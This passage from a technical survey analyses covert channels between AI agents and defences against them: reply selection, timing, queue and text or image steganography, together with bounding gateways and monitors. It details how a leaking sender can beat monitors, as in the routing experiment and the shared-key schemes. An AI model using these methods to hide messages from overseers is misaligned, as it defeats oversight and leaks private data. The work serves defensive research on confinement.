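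### Leakage over several rounds

Suppose an honest agent sends a short message two-thirds of the time and a long one the rest of the time. A leaking agent wants to reveal a secret bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the secret is 0, it always sends a short message. If the secret is 1, it sends a long message two-thirds of the time. Overall, two-thirds of its messages are still short. A receiver who sees a long message knows the secret is 1, and a short message makes 0 three times as likely as 1. This leaks 0.459 bits, the most possible without changing the distribution.

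With two independent secret bits and two messages, repeating the scheme would leak 0.918 bits. Pandey and colleagues calculated that the agent can do better. If it knows both secrets before it starts, it can leak 1.394 bits. One way is to assign the four possible pairs of secrets as follows:

| Pair of secrets | Messages sent |
|---|---|
| First pair | short, short (always) |
| Second pair | short, short (7/9) or long, long (2/9) |
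| Third pair | short, long (8/9) or long, long (1/9) |
| Fourth pair | long, short (8/9) or long, long (1/9) |

Each pair of secrets has probability 1/4, so the agent sends two short messages with probability 4/9, a short one then a long one with probability 2/9, a long one then a short one with probability 2/9, and two long messages with probability 1/9. The honest agent sends them with the same probabilities.

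If the agent learns the second secret only after sending the first message, the maximum is 1.099 bits. This exceeds 0.918 bits because the second message can also reduce the receiver's remaining uncertainty about the first secret. After a short first message, the receiver is unsure about both secrets, and the best second message carries about 0.73 bits about the pair. After a long first message, the receiver already knows the first secret, and the second message carries 0.459 bits.

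These totals are consistent with Tailor's theorem that limits on each turn add up to a limit on the whole transcript. The theorem requires a limit that holds after any history, and 0.459 bits is only the maximum for one secret and one message in isolation. The entropy of a message, 0.918 bits, is a limit that holds after any history, so two turns can leak at most 1.837 bits, which is more than either agent achieves. As the number of rounds grows, an agent that knows all the secrets in advance can get arbitrarily close to 0.918 bits per message, so measuring one round in isolation would understate its long-run rate by half.

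The monitor also has to check the joint distribution of the messages. Suppose two honest message bits are independent coin flips, while a leaking agent always makes them equal. Each bit looks normal by itself, but honest bits would match only half the time. A similar pattern can expose an agent that leaks the same fact in every message. The agent can avoid this by encoding a lasting fact once and behaving honestly afterwards. Pandey and colleagues note that the distribution of the whole transcript can then stay unchanged if honest messages depend on the private state only through the task state and the fact is independent of the task states.

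### Choosing among honest replies

A language model can produce many acceptable replies to the same request. Pandey and colleagues studied a sender that uses this choice to pass on a secret. A public convention assigns "yes" or "no" to every reply, and the sender generates several replies and picks one that matches the secret. The honest model could have written any of them, so no single message needs to look odd. The sender must control the software that runs the model, as in a compromised agent.

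Selection can still change how often different replies appear, because honest replies may contain hints about B. Suppose the text of a reply makes it 70% likely that B is "yes", and the reply stands for "yes" under the convention. A sender with many candidates will send it about 1.4 times as often as an honest assistant would, or only 0.6 times as often if the same text stood for "no". A monitor that knows the convention can look for an excess of replies whose hints agree with their coded value.

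Pandey and colleagues proved an exact relation for the balanced case, in which B is equally likely to be "yes" or "no" for each route, and an honest reply is equally likely to stand for either value whatever the record. With k candidates,

change in message distribution = (1 − 2^−k) × D,

where D measures how strongly honest messages depend on B. It is the average distance between 1/2 and the probability of "yes" given the message. The change on the left is the total variation distance, the largest amount by which any test's detection rate on a single message can exceed its false-alarm rate.

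If honest messages reveal nothing about B, D is zero and no test of the messages and routes can detect the selection. A monitor needs 1/c messages, up to a constant factor, where c is the average squared relative change in how often each message appears. If c = 0.01, the theorem's bounds imply that a monitor needs between about 70 and 830 messages for its detection rate to exceed its false-alarm rate by 50 percentage points. If honest messages depended half as strongly on B, c would fall to a quarter of its value and the monitor would need four times as many messages.

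Training or instructing an assistant not to hint at private facts reduces accidental leaks but makes deliberate leaks harder to spot.

### The routing experiment

Pandey and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model. It read 64 synthetic incident records, four for each of the 16 routes, and wrote a fault domain, a severity level and a short summary. Its instructions prohibited disclosing or hinting at the administrative details, which included B. A simple program read the route from each message.

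With 16 candidate replies per message, the receiver recovered B correctly in all 8,192 test rounds. Applying the same convention to honest messages gave the right answer 49.90% of the time, about the same as guessing. The leaking sender routed 98.60% of incidents correctly, compared with 98.90% for the honest one. That difference is within the range expected from chance, and a second honest run scored 98.69%. With fewer candidates, the receiver still recovered B in 87.02% of rounds with two and 96.51% with four.

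The researchers scored monitors by AUC, the probability that a monitor rates a random leaking message as more suspicious than a random honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Three general-purpose monitors, which used format, spelling patterns and how improbable the text was under the model, scored between 0.490 and 0.504. A monitor given the sender's method for selecting replies scored 0.645 on single messages and 0.972 on groups of 16.

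That monitor succeeded because the honest model did not always withhold administrative details as instructed. It stated at least one in 18.8% of its messages, and its messages carried an estimated 0.26 bits about B. The theorem limits the AUC for a single message to 0.671, so the monitor was already close to the best possible. It also had access to information that a deployed monitor would probably lack, such as the model's exact tokens and their probabilities under all 64 records. At a fixed alarm threshold, it flagged 36 of the 64 leaking groups and one of the 64 honest groups.

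A second sender, added after the main experiment, drew on replies to other records with the same route to keep each route's message distribution nearly unchanged. The receiver still recovered B in 97.72% of rounds. The monitor's AUC fell to 0.504 on single messages and 0.540 on groups of 16, neither clearly different from guessing. The sender gave up about two percentage points of reliability to evade the monitor that had worked best. With a fresh secret bit in each message, this error rate corresponds to roughly 0.84 bits per message, or about 8,400 bits in 10,000 messages. A sender bound by the square-root law would send on the order of a hundred bits in the same number of messages.

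The experiment used one small model and one artificial task with a short list of known records. A sender handling real incidents would find it harder to estimate how honest messages are distributed, and a monitor that watched long enough could detect even small errors in that estimate. But the monitor would have the same difficulty estimating the distribution.

### Adding trusted records of the private state

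A monitor could do better with a trusted record of B for each message, because it could check whether J matches B. In the table above, the leaking assistant's choice always matches, while the honest assistant's matches half the time. If the two assistants are equally likely beforehand, one message lets the monitor identify the right one with probability 3/4. The honest assistant has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching ten messages in a row. In the experiment, a monitor given B and the convention caught every leaking group of 16 from both senders and falsely flagged 2.93% of honest groups.

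To keep such records, the monitor needs access to the private facts it is supposed to protect, so it would probably have to run inside the same trust boundary as the assistant. It also needs some information about the convention. With the exact joint distribution of private states and messages, it could calculate the leakage I(S;Z) directly, but free-text messages rarely repeat, so estimating that distribution would take an enormous number of samples.

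Even a complete record of private states, messages and actions cannot reveal a hidden channel if the sender and receiver share a secret key, like the random bit K that disguised B in the first section. Each of the four combinations of B and J then has probability 1/4, as with the honest assistant, so a monitor finds no difference, while the receiver uses the key to recover B every time. Pandey and colleagues prove that in the balanced case the same is true of a sender that selects among a model's replies, except that the receiver occasionally gets a wrong answer when none of the replies fits.

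The two agents may not need to arrange a key beforehand. *Public key steganography* gives protocols that let two parties agree on a key through innocent-looking messages, secure under standard cryptographic assumptions. Pandey and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Vaikuntanathan and Zamir that AI agents can hold conversations that stay hidden even from an auditor who knows both agents' private information, provided the auditor cannot break the underlying cryptography.

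To catch a sender with a key, an auditor has to control or record the random numbers behind the agent's choices as well as its private state. Rinberg and colleagues' verifier does this by rerunning the model with the same random seed. Limits on the number of choices hold whether or not the agents share a key. Pandey and colleagues use such a limit in their canonical interface, which reduces each message to its route before the receiver sees it.

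## Timing channels, and what delay does to them

Even if a gateway makes every message identical, the sender can still pass information through timing, because the receiver sees when each message arrives. Measuring this channel requires counting bits per second as well as bits per message.

### Actions that take different times

Suppose an agent's actions last t₁, t₂, … seconds and the receiver can tell which one it took. Let N(T) be the number of different action sequences that fill exactly T seconds. The last action in a sequence takes up one of the times tᵢ, and any shorter sequence can come before it, so

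N(T) = N(T − t₁) + N(T − t₂) + ….

N(T) grows roughly as xᵀ, where x is the largest root of

Σ x^(−tᵢ) = 1.

Shannon showed in 1948 that the capacity is log₂ x bits per second.

With actions of 1 and 2 seconds, x is the golden ratio, 1.618, and the capacity is 0.694 bits per second. In ten seconds, the agent can choose among 89 sequences, which is 6.5 bits. A sender that uses the two actions equally often sends 1 bit per action, but its actions average 1.5 seconds, so it sends 0.667 bits per second. A sender reaches capacity by taking the short action 62% of the time, which sends 0.96 bits per action and lowers the average to 1.38 seconds.

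Doubling both times, to 2 and 4 seconds, halves the capacity to 0.347 bits per second. Adding one second to each of the original times instead, for 2 and 3 seconds, lowers it to 0.406. Both figures apply when the agent has to wait out the delay before it can act again. If a gateway holds every message for exactly one second while the agent carries on working, the sequence arrives a second late with the same intervals, and the capacity does not change.

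If an action can last any whole number of seconds, the capacity rises from 0.694 to 1 bit per second. If the receiver can also distinguish half-seconds, and actions can last any whole number of half-seconds, the capacity doubles to 2 bits per second. Without noise, the capacity grows without limit as clocks become more precise.

### Noise from other traffic

Real timing channels usually have some noise. *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel* (Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang, 1996) describes two programs, a sender and a receiver, that take turns on one processor. The receiver submits a job and times it. The job takes time t₁ if the sender stays idle, and twice as long, t₂, if the sender also submits a job. A third program, unrelated to the signalling, may submit a job too, so the receiver sometimes measures t₂ when the sender was idle, but it never measures t₁ when the sender submitted a job.

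Let p be the probability that a short signal arrives as a short one, and q = 1 − p. The capacity is then log₂ w bits per second, where w is the positive root of

w^(−t₂) + p q^(q/p) w^(−t₁) = 1.

This formula applies to any pair of times and reduces to the noiseless formula when p = 1. For times of 1 and 2 seconds, the capacity falls from 0.694 to 0.493 bits per second if other traffic spoils one short signal in ten, and to 0.180 if it spoils half of them. Ordinary traffic on a shared resource reduces the channel's capacity considerably but doesn't eliminate it. Moskowitz and colleagues found the same kind of channel in a three-station computer network, where one station's message doubles the time a control signal takes to come round.

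### The least capacity a random server can have

A more general model treats the path from sender to receiver as a queue. Messages arrive at times the sender chooses, and a server handles them one at a time, in order, taking a random time over each. The receiver sees only the times at which they leave. This model covers both a gateway that deliberately delays messages and an ordinary busy computer.

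Anantharam and Verdú (1996), in *Bits through queues*, calculated the capacity when service times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are the most common and there is no maximum. If the server can handle an average of μ messages per second, the capacity is μ/e nats per second, or about 0.53μ bits per second. They also proved that no other distribution of independent service times with the same mean gives a lower capacity.

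The exponential distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution over non-negative values with a given mean, so it hides the most for a given slowdown. A defender who can tolerate an average service time of one second, and draws each time independently, should therefore use an exponential distribution. The channel can still carry 0.53 bits per second. Reducing that to 0.053 bits per second requires an average service time of ten seconds.

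The receiver can decode at this rate without knowing how the delays are distributed, provided the sender knows the distribution and chooses a suitable code. Sundaresan and Verdú (2000), in *Robust Decoding for Timing Channels*, analysed a receiver that picks the message whose sending times would explain the observed departures with the least total service time. They proved that for each service-time distribution with mean 1/μ, some code lets this receiver decode reliably at rates up to μ/e nats per second. The receiver only has to add, subtract and compare, but it must check every possible message, and the number of messages grows exponentially with the length of the transmission.

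They also considered a server that deliberately tries to disrupt the channel. Ordinary service takes 1/μ₁ seconds on average, and the server may add any pattern of delays that averages at most 1/μ₂ seconds per message. If the sender and receiver share a code that the server doesn't know, they can still communicate at

μ₁μ₂ / (e(μ₁ + μ₂)) nats per second,

which is 1/e nats per average total service time. If ordinary service takes one second on average, adding another second can at best halve the guaranteed rate, from 0.53 to 0.27 bits per second. Unlimited delays would close the channel, but they would also stop the legitimate messages from getting through at a useful rate.

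This lower limit applies to a server that only delays messages. A gateway that can also send its own messages can go below it, as the later discussion of paced release explains.

### Channels through a shared queue

Two agents can communicate through timing even if neither can send the other anything. In *A Covert Queueing Channel in FCFS Schedulers*, Ghassami and Kiyavash (2017) analysed two users who share a first-come-first-served scheduler that handles one packet per time slot. Each user sends packets only to their own destination. The receiver sends a steady stream of probe packets, and the sender's packets delay them, so the receiver can count the packets the sender sent between two probes.

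If the receiver sends a probe in every slot, any packet from the sender delays the next probe and can signal a 1. But the sender and receiver together then send more than one packet per slot, so the queue grows without limit. Each bit takes 1.5 slots on average, for a rate of 0.667 bits per slot. If the receiver instead probes every second slot, it can tell whether the sender sent 0, 1 or 2 packets, although not in which slot. This gives log₂ 3 bits every two slots, or 0.79 bits per slot. The best strategy mixes the two probing rates and reaches 0.8114 bits per slot, which is the capacity when the queue has to remain stable.

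The result assumes that the scheduler is deterministic and that the two users agree on the probes in advance. It probably applies to AI agents that call the same queued tool or model server. A gateway that only controls the agents' messages to each other would leave this channel open, so the operator would also need to give each agent its own share of the tool or server, or control the timing of its calls.

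### Timing that looks normal

Timing channels also escape the square-root law from the previous section. Mukherjee and Ulukus considered honest messages that already arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of λ per second. A sender can encode data in intervals that look the same. If the receiver sees the messages through an exponential server of rate μ₁, any rate below

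λ log₂(μ₁/λ) bits per second

is possible without detection. This is the full capacity of the channel at that message rate, so avoiding detection costs the sender nothing.

The two agents may need a shared key. The scheme reaches the full rate without one if the monitor sees the messages through a slower server than the receiver does, but it needs about 1 bit of key per message if the monitor's server is twice as fast as the receiver's.

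These results depend on honest timing being random in this particular way. If honest agents reported exactly once a minute, a dishonest agent could hide much less information in its timing. But the time a language-model agent takes to complete a task generally varies, so a defender should not rely on a monitor to detect a timing channel.

### Coarse clocks and rounded send times

One defence is to give the receiver a clock that ticks less often, so that it can tell only which two ticks an event fell between. This doesn't slow anything down, but it works only if the defender controls every clock the receiver can use. It might work between two agents in the same sandbox, but not when the receiver is an outside agent with its own clock.

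Vasilikos, Nielson and colleagues showed in *Timing Leaks and Coarse-Grained Clocks* that a coarser clock can leak more than a finer one. Suppose a secret determines whether a program finishes after 2 or 3 seconds. A clock that ticks every two seconds reads 2 in both cases and reveals nothing. A clock that ticks every three seconds reads 0 in the first case and 3 in the second, which reveals the secret. They also proved that coarsening never increases the leak if the new interval is a multiple of the old one and the program always takes the same time for a given secret.

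A receiver can also measure time more precisely than its clock allows. After the event it wants to time, it repeats a short operation until the next tick and counts the repetitions. If the clock ticks every 100 milliseconds and the receiver completes 37 one-millisecond operations by the next tick, the event happened about 37 milliseconds before that tick.

Vasilikos and colleagues found a stronger method that repeats an operation longer than the tick interval. With a clock that ticks every 10 units, counting operations of 2 units cannot distinguish an event at time 8 from one at time 9. Repeating an operation of 19 units can, because the tenth clock reading is 170 if the event was at time 8 and 180 if it was at time 9. The method works when the length of the operation and the tick interval have no common factor.

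A gateway can achieve a similar effect against outside receivers by rounding send times, for example by holding each message until the next whole second. The receiver's own clock then doesn't help it recover the original time. Messages that are ready at random moments wait half a second on average.

Some information still gets through the rounding. Two messages sent 0.2 seconds apart fall on either side of a whole second about 20% of the time, and two sent 0.8 seconds apart do so about 80% of the time. A receiver who guesses which gap the agent used is right 80% of the time, so each gap conveys 0.28 bits. A sender that knows the gateway's schedule can do better by leaving gaps of exactly one or two seconds, which rounding doesn't change. That gives the 0.694 bits per second calculated at the start of this section.

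In May 2026, Metere measured the effect of rounding in a gateway for language-model agents. A test attacker hid random bits in the gaps between messages, and a receiver tried to recover them from the intervals it saw. With rounding alone, about one-fifth of the channel remained open.

### Random delay

Adding a random delay to each message makes the intervals the receiver sees noisier, but it slows messages by the average delay. Metere includes random delay as a low-overhead option that can always be on and reduces the leak without eliminating it.

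How much a random delay disrupts a timing channel depends on the delay's distribution. Suppose the gateway delays each message by a uniformly distributed time between 0 and 10 seconds. An agent can respond at once to signal a 0, or wait 10 seconds to signal a 1. An immediate response arrives within 10 seconds and a late one takes between 10 and 20, so the receiver can always tell them apart. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, rejected uniformly distributed delays for this reason. An exponentially distributed delay has no maximum, so some chance of confusion remains however long the agent waits, although a practical system has to cap the delay.

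Random delays work less well when messages are infrequent. According to *Timing Capacity of Queues with Random Arrival*, an exponential server with rate μ has a capacity of λ ln(μ/λ) nats per second when messages pass through it at rate λ. Each message therefore carries log₂(μ/λ) bits, which increases as messages become rarer. Suppose the routing assistant sends one report a minute on average. With exponential delays, the figures are:

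| Average random delay | Average wait, including queueing | Timing capacity per report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 second | 5.9 bits |
| 5 seconds | 5.5 seconds | 3.6 bits |
| 10 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.6 bits |
| 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 1.6 bits |
| 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 1 bit |
| 50 seconds | 5 minutes | 0.26 bits |

Each doubling of the delay removes only one bit per report. The wait rises faster than the delay, because reports begin to queue behind one another. (The waits assume that honest reports arrive at random.)

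Timing also adds to whatever the content carries. Aptel and Tchamkerten (2018), in *Bits Through Queues With Feedback*, restate a result from Anantharam and Verdú's paper. If the timing capacity at message rate λ is C(λ) and each message's content can carry C₀ bits, the total capacity is the largest value of

C(λ) + λC₀

over all message rates the server can handle. In the earlier tool-call example, the choice of review time and next step still carried 5 bits after the gateway had tidied up the format. At one report a minute and an average delay of one second, timing would raise this to 10.9 bits per report.

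If nothing limits the number of messages, the server is exponential, and each message's content can carry more than 1.44 bits, the best strategy is to send messages as fast as the server can handle them, and timing adds almost nothing. Timing defences therefore matter most when the task or the gateway limits the number of messages, or when the content carries very little information.

Tavan, Yates and Bajwa (2014), in *Bits Through Bufferless Queues*, found that with exponential delays, a gateway that discards messages arriving while it is busy lowers the channel's capacity by less than 10%. That is a small reduction, given that the gateway also loses legitimate messages. Anantharam and Verdú proved that letting the sender see when its messages leave does not raise the capacity if delays are exponential. Aptel and Tchamkerten showed that it does for some other distributions, including uniform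 delays, which is another reason to prefer exponential ones.

A gateway can coordinate its delays instead of drawing each one independently. *An information-theoretic and game-theoretic study of timing channels* (Giles and Hajek, 2002) models this as a game between a sender and a gateway with a limit on its maximum delay, its average delay or the number of messages it can hold. In a thesis with the same title, Giles (2000) found that gateways limit the leak well by releasing messages in batches at regular intervals. The receiver can then see how many messages are in each batch but not when each one reached the gateway. If a batch holds from zero to three messages, the count reveals at most 2 bits per interval.

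### The Pump

The US Naval Research Laboratory's Pump, designed by Kang and Moskowitz, protects systems where information may flow in only one direction. A low-security system sends data to a high-security one and needs acknowledgements so that it knows when to resend. But if the high-security system controls when acknowledgements go out, it can use their timing to leak secrets. Removing acknowledgements would close this channel but make delivery unreliable. If an acknowledgement takes at least O seconds, the worst-case leak is 1/O bits per second.

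The Pump sits between the two systems and works as follows:

1. The low system sends a message, which the Pump stores in a buffer with room for n messages.
2. The Pump acknowledges the message itself, without waiting for the high system to read it.
3. It first waits for a random, exponentially distributed time. It sets the average of this delay so that acknowledgements keep pace with the high system's recent average response time.
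4. The high system collects messages from the buffer at its own speed.

Acknowledgements to the low system still slow down when the high system has been slow for a while, but their timing generally doesn't reveal how long the high system took over any one message. It can when the buffer is full, because the Pump then can't accept another message until the high system removes one. Matching the two speeds keeps the buffer from filling up in normal use.

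To signal clearly, a high system has to respond slowly enough to fill the buffer. This raises the average response time and slows all later acknowledgements, including those that carry the signal. Suppose an acknowledgement takes at least O seconds and the buffer holds n messages. Kang and Moskowitz estimated that the worst-case leak falls from 1/O to 1/(nO) bits per second, provided the Pump averages over at least n responses. With a minimum of 10 milliseconds and a buffer of 100 messages, the leak falls from 100 bits per second to 1.

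In normal use the Pump barely reduces performance, because the low system could not usefully send faster than the high system reads. A system loses performance from slow responses mainly when it tries to signal with them. However, the 1/(nO) figure is not fully proved, because the high system could also signal by gradually changing its average speed. Kang and Moskowitz judged that this would not exceed the bound but left the full analysis for later.

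A similar buffer could help when an outside service sends data to an AI agent that holds secrets and the service needs only confirmations in return. It does not help when the agent has to send substantive replies, because their content and timing can also leak secrets.

### Predictive mitigation

*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) introduced a defence that limits the total leak without knowing how the program works. The gateway predicts when outputs will be ready and releases them at the predicted times. An output that is ready early waits. If an output is late, the receiver sees that the prediction failed, and the gateway switches to a new schedule. The release times leak information only when a prediction fails.

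For example, suppose a gateway starts with one release per second and doubles the interval after each failure, meaning each time it has nothing to release. The first failure takes at least 1 second, the second at least 2 more, the third at least 4 more, and so on. N failures therefore take at least 2ᴺ − 1 seconds, so at most 16 fit in a day of 86,400 seconds. The release times depend only on when the failures happened. Identifying the second in which a failure happened takes about 16.4 bits, so the release times can leak at most 16 × 16.4 ≈ 262 bits a day. Without the doubling, an agent that could fill or skip each one-second slot could leak 86,400 bits a day.

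The bound also grows very slowly after that. Leaking the example 512-bit encryption key from earlier sections would take at least 97 days.

The same delays also slow an honest agent. After ten failures, this gateway would release only one message every 17 minutes. An agent that was idle overnight would be nearly unusable in the morning. A gentler schedule, or one that occasionally returns to a faster rate, would improve performance but allow more leakage. Askarov and colleagues show that their method can meet any chosen limit on leakage, with a corresponding loss of performance.

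*Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2011) extends the method to systems that answer requests from many clients. Its main change is to let predictions depend on any public information as well as past timing. For example, if everyone can see that no request is pending, the gateway can predict that there will be no output, so silence no longer counts as a failed prediction. For an AI agent, the gateway might use the type of request to predict how long the answer will take. It must not use anything the agent can secretly influence, because the schedule would then leak information.

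### Paced release

Under paced release, the gateway follows a fixed schedule and sends one message in every time slot, regardless of when the agent produced it, so the receiver sees constant intervals. In Metere's test, this closed the timing channel, one-fifth of which had remained open after rounding. The receiver did no better than chance, and the measured mutual information was zero.

The test attacker sent messages quickly enough that one was always waiting when the next release was due. An agent that sends more slowly can leave gaps, and how much it can signal with them depends on how the gateway treats late messages. Some gateways might only enforce a minimum interval, releasing a late message as soon as it arrives. If the minimum is one second and the receiver can distinguish tenths of a second, the agent can choose gaps of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 seconds and so on. The formula at the start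 of this section gives a capacity of 2.6 bits per second. If late messages must wait for the next fixed slot, the capacity falls to 1 bit per second.

That last bit comes from empty slots, because the receiver can see in each slot whether the agent has a message waiting.

Paced release is not clearly better than random delay if nothing fills the empty slots. Suppose honest reports arrive at random, once a minute on average, and the gateway has a slot every 30 seconds. The average wait is 30 seconds. A leaking agent that fills half of the slots sends up to 1 bit per slot, or 2 bits per report. An exponential random delay with the same average wait leaves 1.6 bits per report, as the table above shows.

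A gateway can reduce the timing capacity to zero by filling every empty slot with a dummy message that the receiver can't tell from a real one, because all slots then look the same. This takes the gateway below the limit that Sundaresan and Verdú proved for servers that only delay messages. In the 30-second example, the gateway sends one dummy for every real report, and the average wait remains. Metere leaves dummy traffic off by default because it is intrusive, and makes paced release optional because users of an interactive agent would notice the delay. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating system for agents that also includes paced output.

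Dummies work best against an observer who sees only encrypted traffic. The outside agent in the routing example reads the messages, and normally has to know which reports are real to act on them. If it can recognise a dummy, the sending agent can still signal by choosing whether to fill each slot with a real report or a dummy.

To close the channel against a receiver like this, the gateway has to determine for itself whether a report is due. It could count incoming incidents and require one report for each, in a fixed slot. If the assistant has nothing ready in time, the gateway sends one of the 16 ordinary routes as a default. Withholding a report then has the same effect as choosing that route, so there are still only 16 possible outcomes. However, the default will misroute some incidents when an honest assistant is slow.

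## Coarsening the action space

A gateway can shrink a hidden channel by merging outputs that are equivalent for the task. It sorts the agent's possible outputs into K groups and replaces each output with its group's canonical form, a fixed text, before forwarding it, so differences within a group never reach the receiver. Rounding Lampson's bills to whole dollars works this way, because it merges every 100 possible amounts into one.

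### The limit of log₂ K bits

Let C be the canonical form that the gateway sends in place of the agent's message Z. The gateway works out C from Z alone, so the data-processing inequality and the counting bound together give

I(S;C) ≤ H(C) ≤ log₂ K.

As with the earlier cap on H(Z|R), a secret key shared by the agent and the receiver doesn't raise the limit if the key is independent of the private state S. They can use the key to change what each canonical form stands for from one message to the next, but the agent still has only K forms to choose from.

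In the routing experiment described earlier, Pandey and colleagues placed a gateway between the assistant and the outside agent. The gateway read each message with the same parser as the receiver and sent on one of 16 fixed texts, one per route, or the single word REJECT if it found no valid route. These 17 possible outputs (K = 17) give the limit of 4.09 bits from the first section. If the gateway had used five different error messages instead of REJECT, the assistant could have chosen among those too, and the limit would have been log₂ 21 ≈ 4.39 bits.

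This gateway doesn't change the receiver's actions, provided the receiver acts only on the route it parses and the canonical text parses to the same route as the original message. Pandey and colleagues compared the receiver's action with and without the gateway for 57,344 messages and found no differences. The gateway also preserves mistakes, because it doesn't determine which route is correct. It therefore needs no access to the private records, unlike a monitor that checks messages against B.

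### A stronger limit for tasks with one correct answer

An assistant can send 4.09 bits per message only if it ignores its task. If it mostly names the correct route, it has much less freedom. Let h(R) be the correct canonical form for route R, and let ε be the probability that the gateway's output C differs from h(R).

Someone who already knows the correct route can be uncertain about two things: whether the output is correct, and if not, which wrong output it is. Let E record whether the output is wrong. By the chain rule,

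H(C|R) = H(E|R) + H(C|E,R).

The first term is at most h₂(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1−ε) log₂(1−ε), the entropy of an event with probability ε. The second term is zero when the output is correct, because R then determines it. When the output is wrong, which happens with probability ε, at most K−1 possibilities remain. If N is everything in the private state apart from the route, then

I(N;C|R) ≤ H(C|R) ≤ h₂(ε) + ε log₂(K−1).

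In the experiment, the assistant that leaked B by choosing among 16 candidate replies got 115 of 8,192 routes wrong, so ε was 1.4%. The first term of the bound is 0.107 bits and the second is 0.014 × 4 = 0.056 bits. Each message can therefore reveal at most 0.163 bits about everything except the route.

The limit is tighter for a single yes-or-no secret such as B, if both values are equally likely for every route. Pandey and colleagues proved that

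I(B;C|R) ≤ 2ε,

which is 0.028 bits at the measured error rate. To see why, suppose the assistant saves all its errors for records where B is "yes". A wrong route then reveals B with certainty. A correct route makes "yes" slightly less likely than "no", with probability (1/2 − ε)/(1 − ε). The resulting leak is

f(ε) = 1 − (1−ε) h₂((1/2 − ε)/(1 − ε)).

This is 0 bits when ε = 0 and 1 bit when ε = 1/2. In between, the curve is convex, so it stays below the line 2ε.

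At an error rate of 1.4%, f(ε) is only 0.014 bits, but two agents can reach the full 0.028 by concentrating the errors. They could agree to use the odd-and-even code from the first section, which signals B through the route number, in every 36th message. Half of those messages name the wrong route, so the overall error rate is one in 72, or 1.4%. The code delivers one bit every 36 messages, or 0.028 bits per message.

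The receiver in the experiment recovered B in every round without the gateway, but the same decoding method was right 49.95% of the time once the gateway was added. That result alone would be weak evidence, since a different method might do better. However, the proof covers all methods, and at the measured error rate none can be right more than 51.4% of the time. Allowing for sampling error in ε raises the limit on the leak from 0.028 to 0.033 bits, with 95% confidence.

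The limits depend on the error rate as follows, with K = 17:

| Error rate | Limit for all other private information | Limit for one balanced bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.015 bits | 0.002 bits |
| 1.4% | 0.163 bits | 0.028 bits |
| 5% | 0.49 bits | 0.1 bits |
| 50% | 3 bits | 1 bit |

Accuracy and confinement improve together, because an assistant that makes fewer mistakes has fewer wrong answers to signal with. Security measures usually make a system worse at its job, but this one does not. An operator can tighten the limit on hidden signalling by using a more accurate model, or by withdrawing an assistant whose error rate rises.

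The operator has to measure the error rate by checking a sample of routes against trusted answers, and assume that every error could be deliberate. The honest assistant in the experiment got 1.1% of routes wrong, so an assistant able to route perfectly could make that many errors on purpose without standing out. At 0.163 bits per message, it would need at least 3,100 messages to leak the 512-bit encryption key from earlier sections, and the receiver would have to know the correct routes to read it. An assistant that abandoned its task could send the key in about 125 messages.

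The stronger limit requires each task state to have a single correct output. Suppose instead that M of the K canonical forms are equally acceptable. The same argument then gives

H(C|R) ≤ h₂(ε) + (1−ε) log₂ M + ε log₂(K−M).

In the earlier tool call, any of eight review times and any of four next steps were acceptable, so M = 32. There were 16 routes and one option to reject, so K = 16 × 32 + 1 = 513. At an error rate of 1.4%, the limit is 5.2 bits per call. Eliminating the errors would lower it only to 5 bits, because nearly all of the capacity comes from choosing among correct answers.

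### A gateway for ordinary text

Few agents can work with only 17 possible messages. The gateway that Metere described in May 2026 is for agents that write ordinary text and send pictures. It forwards everything except differences it recognises as unnecessary, whereas the routing gateway drops anything it doesn't recognise.

The gateway first converts text to a canonical form by deleting invisible characters, replacing look-alike letters from other alphabets, standardising the character codes and putting the fields of structured data in a fixed order. Metere calls these steps lossless because a human reader sees no change. The lossy steps that follow reduce repeated spaces or punctuation marks to a single one, and replace synonyms, contractions and passive sentences with standard equivalents.

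Metere built programs that hid random bits in each of these places and others that tried to read them after the text had passed through the gateway. By default, the gateway enforces only the lossless steps and a check for passwords and similar credentials. It runs the others in a mode that records problems without changing the message. The results were all or nothing:

| Where the bits were hidden | Default steps only | All steps enforced |
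|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | closed | closed |
| Variation selectors (codes that alter a character's appearance) | closed | closed |
| Text-direction controls | closed | closed |
| Look-alike letters | closed | closed |
| Order of fields | closed | closed |
| Number of spaces | open | closed |
| Repeated punctuation | open | closed |
| Choice of synonym | open | closed |
| Blocks of encoded data | open | closed |

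Metere reports that capacity fell by an average of 60.2% with the default steps and 100% with all of them. The 60.2% average covers eleven channels, not all of which the paper lists separately. The nine channels in the table average a 56% reduction with the default steps. The 100% figure also includes the timing channel, which paced release closed.

The gateway closes the last channel in the table by refusing messages. Base64, a common way to write data as text, uses 64 characters, so each one carries up to 6 bits and a 512-bit key needs only 86 characters. The gateway can't merge such strings, because each one decodes to different data. Instead, it estimates how many bits a message could hide and subtracts that number from the destination's budget, which refills at a fixed rate. When the budget runs out, the gateway delays or blocks further suspicious messages. Legitimate attachments also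 use up the budget.

The lossy steps are off by default because they can damage long blocks of code, formatted tables and attached data. Even the lossless steps are lossless only for some languages. Persian spelling uses one of the invisible characters, and Russian uses many of the look-alike letters, so an agent that writes in either language would need different rules.

Metere also tested word choice, with 40 trials for each of four methods: synonyms carrying one bit per word, synonyms carrying two, contractions, and active or passive voice. The receivers did no better than chance once the gateway had standardised the text. But the gateway standardises only the alternatives on its list, so an agent can still choose which facts to mention, in what order, and in how many sentences. Metere's gateway can also have a language model rewrite the whole message, a method that the section on paraphrasing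 covers.

### Pictures

A pixel in an ordinary digital picture has red, green and blue values, each from 0 to 255. Changing a value's lowest bit makes no visible difference, so hiding data there is a standard trick. Metere's gateway rounds every value to one of 64 evenly spaced levels, which changes each value by 1 on average and by 2 at most.

A receiver that read the lowest bit of each blue value got every bit right without the gateway and 50.6% of bits right with it. The gateway also reduced the accuracy of a receiver that read the second-lowest bit to 50.0%. Rounding to 128 levels instead stopped the first receiver, but the second still got every bit right.

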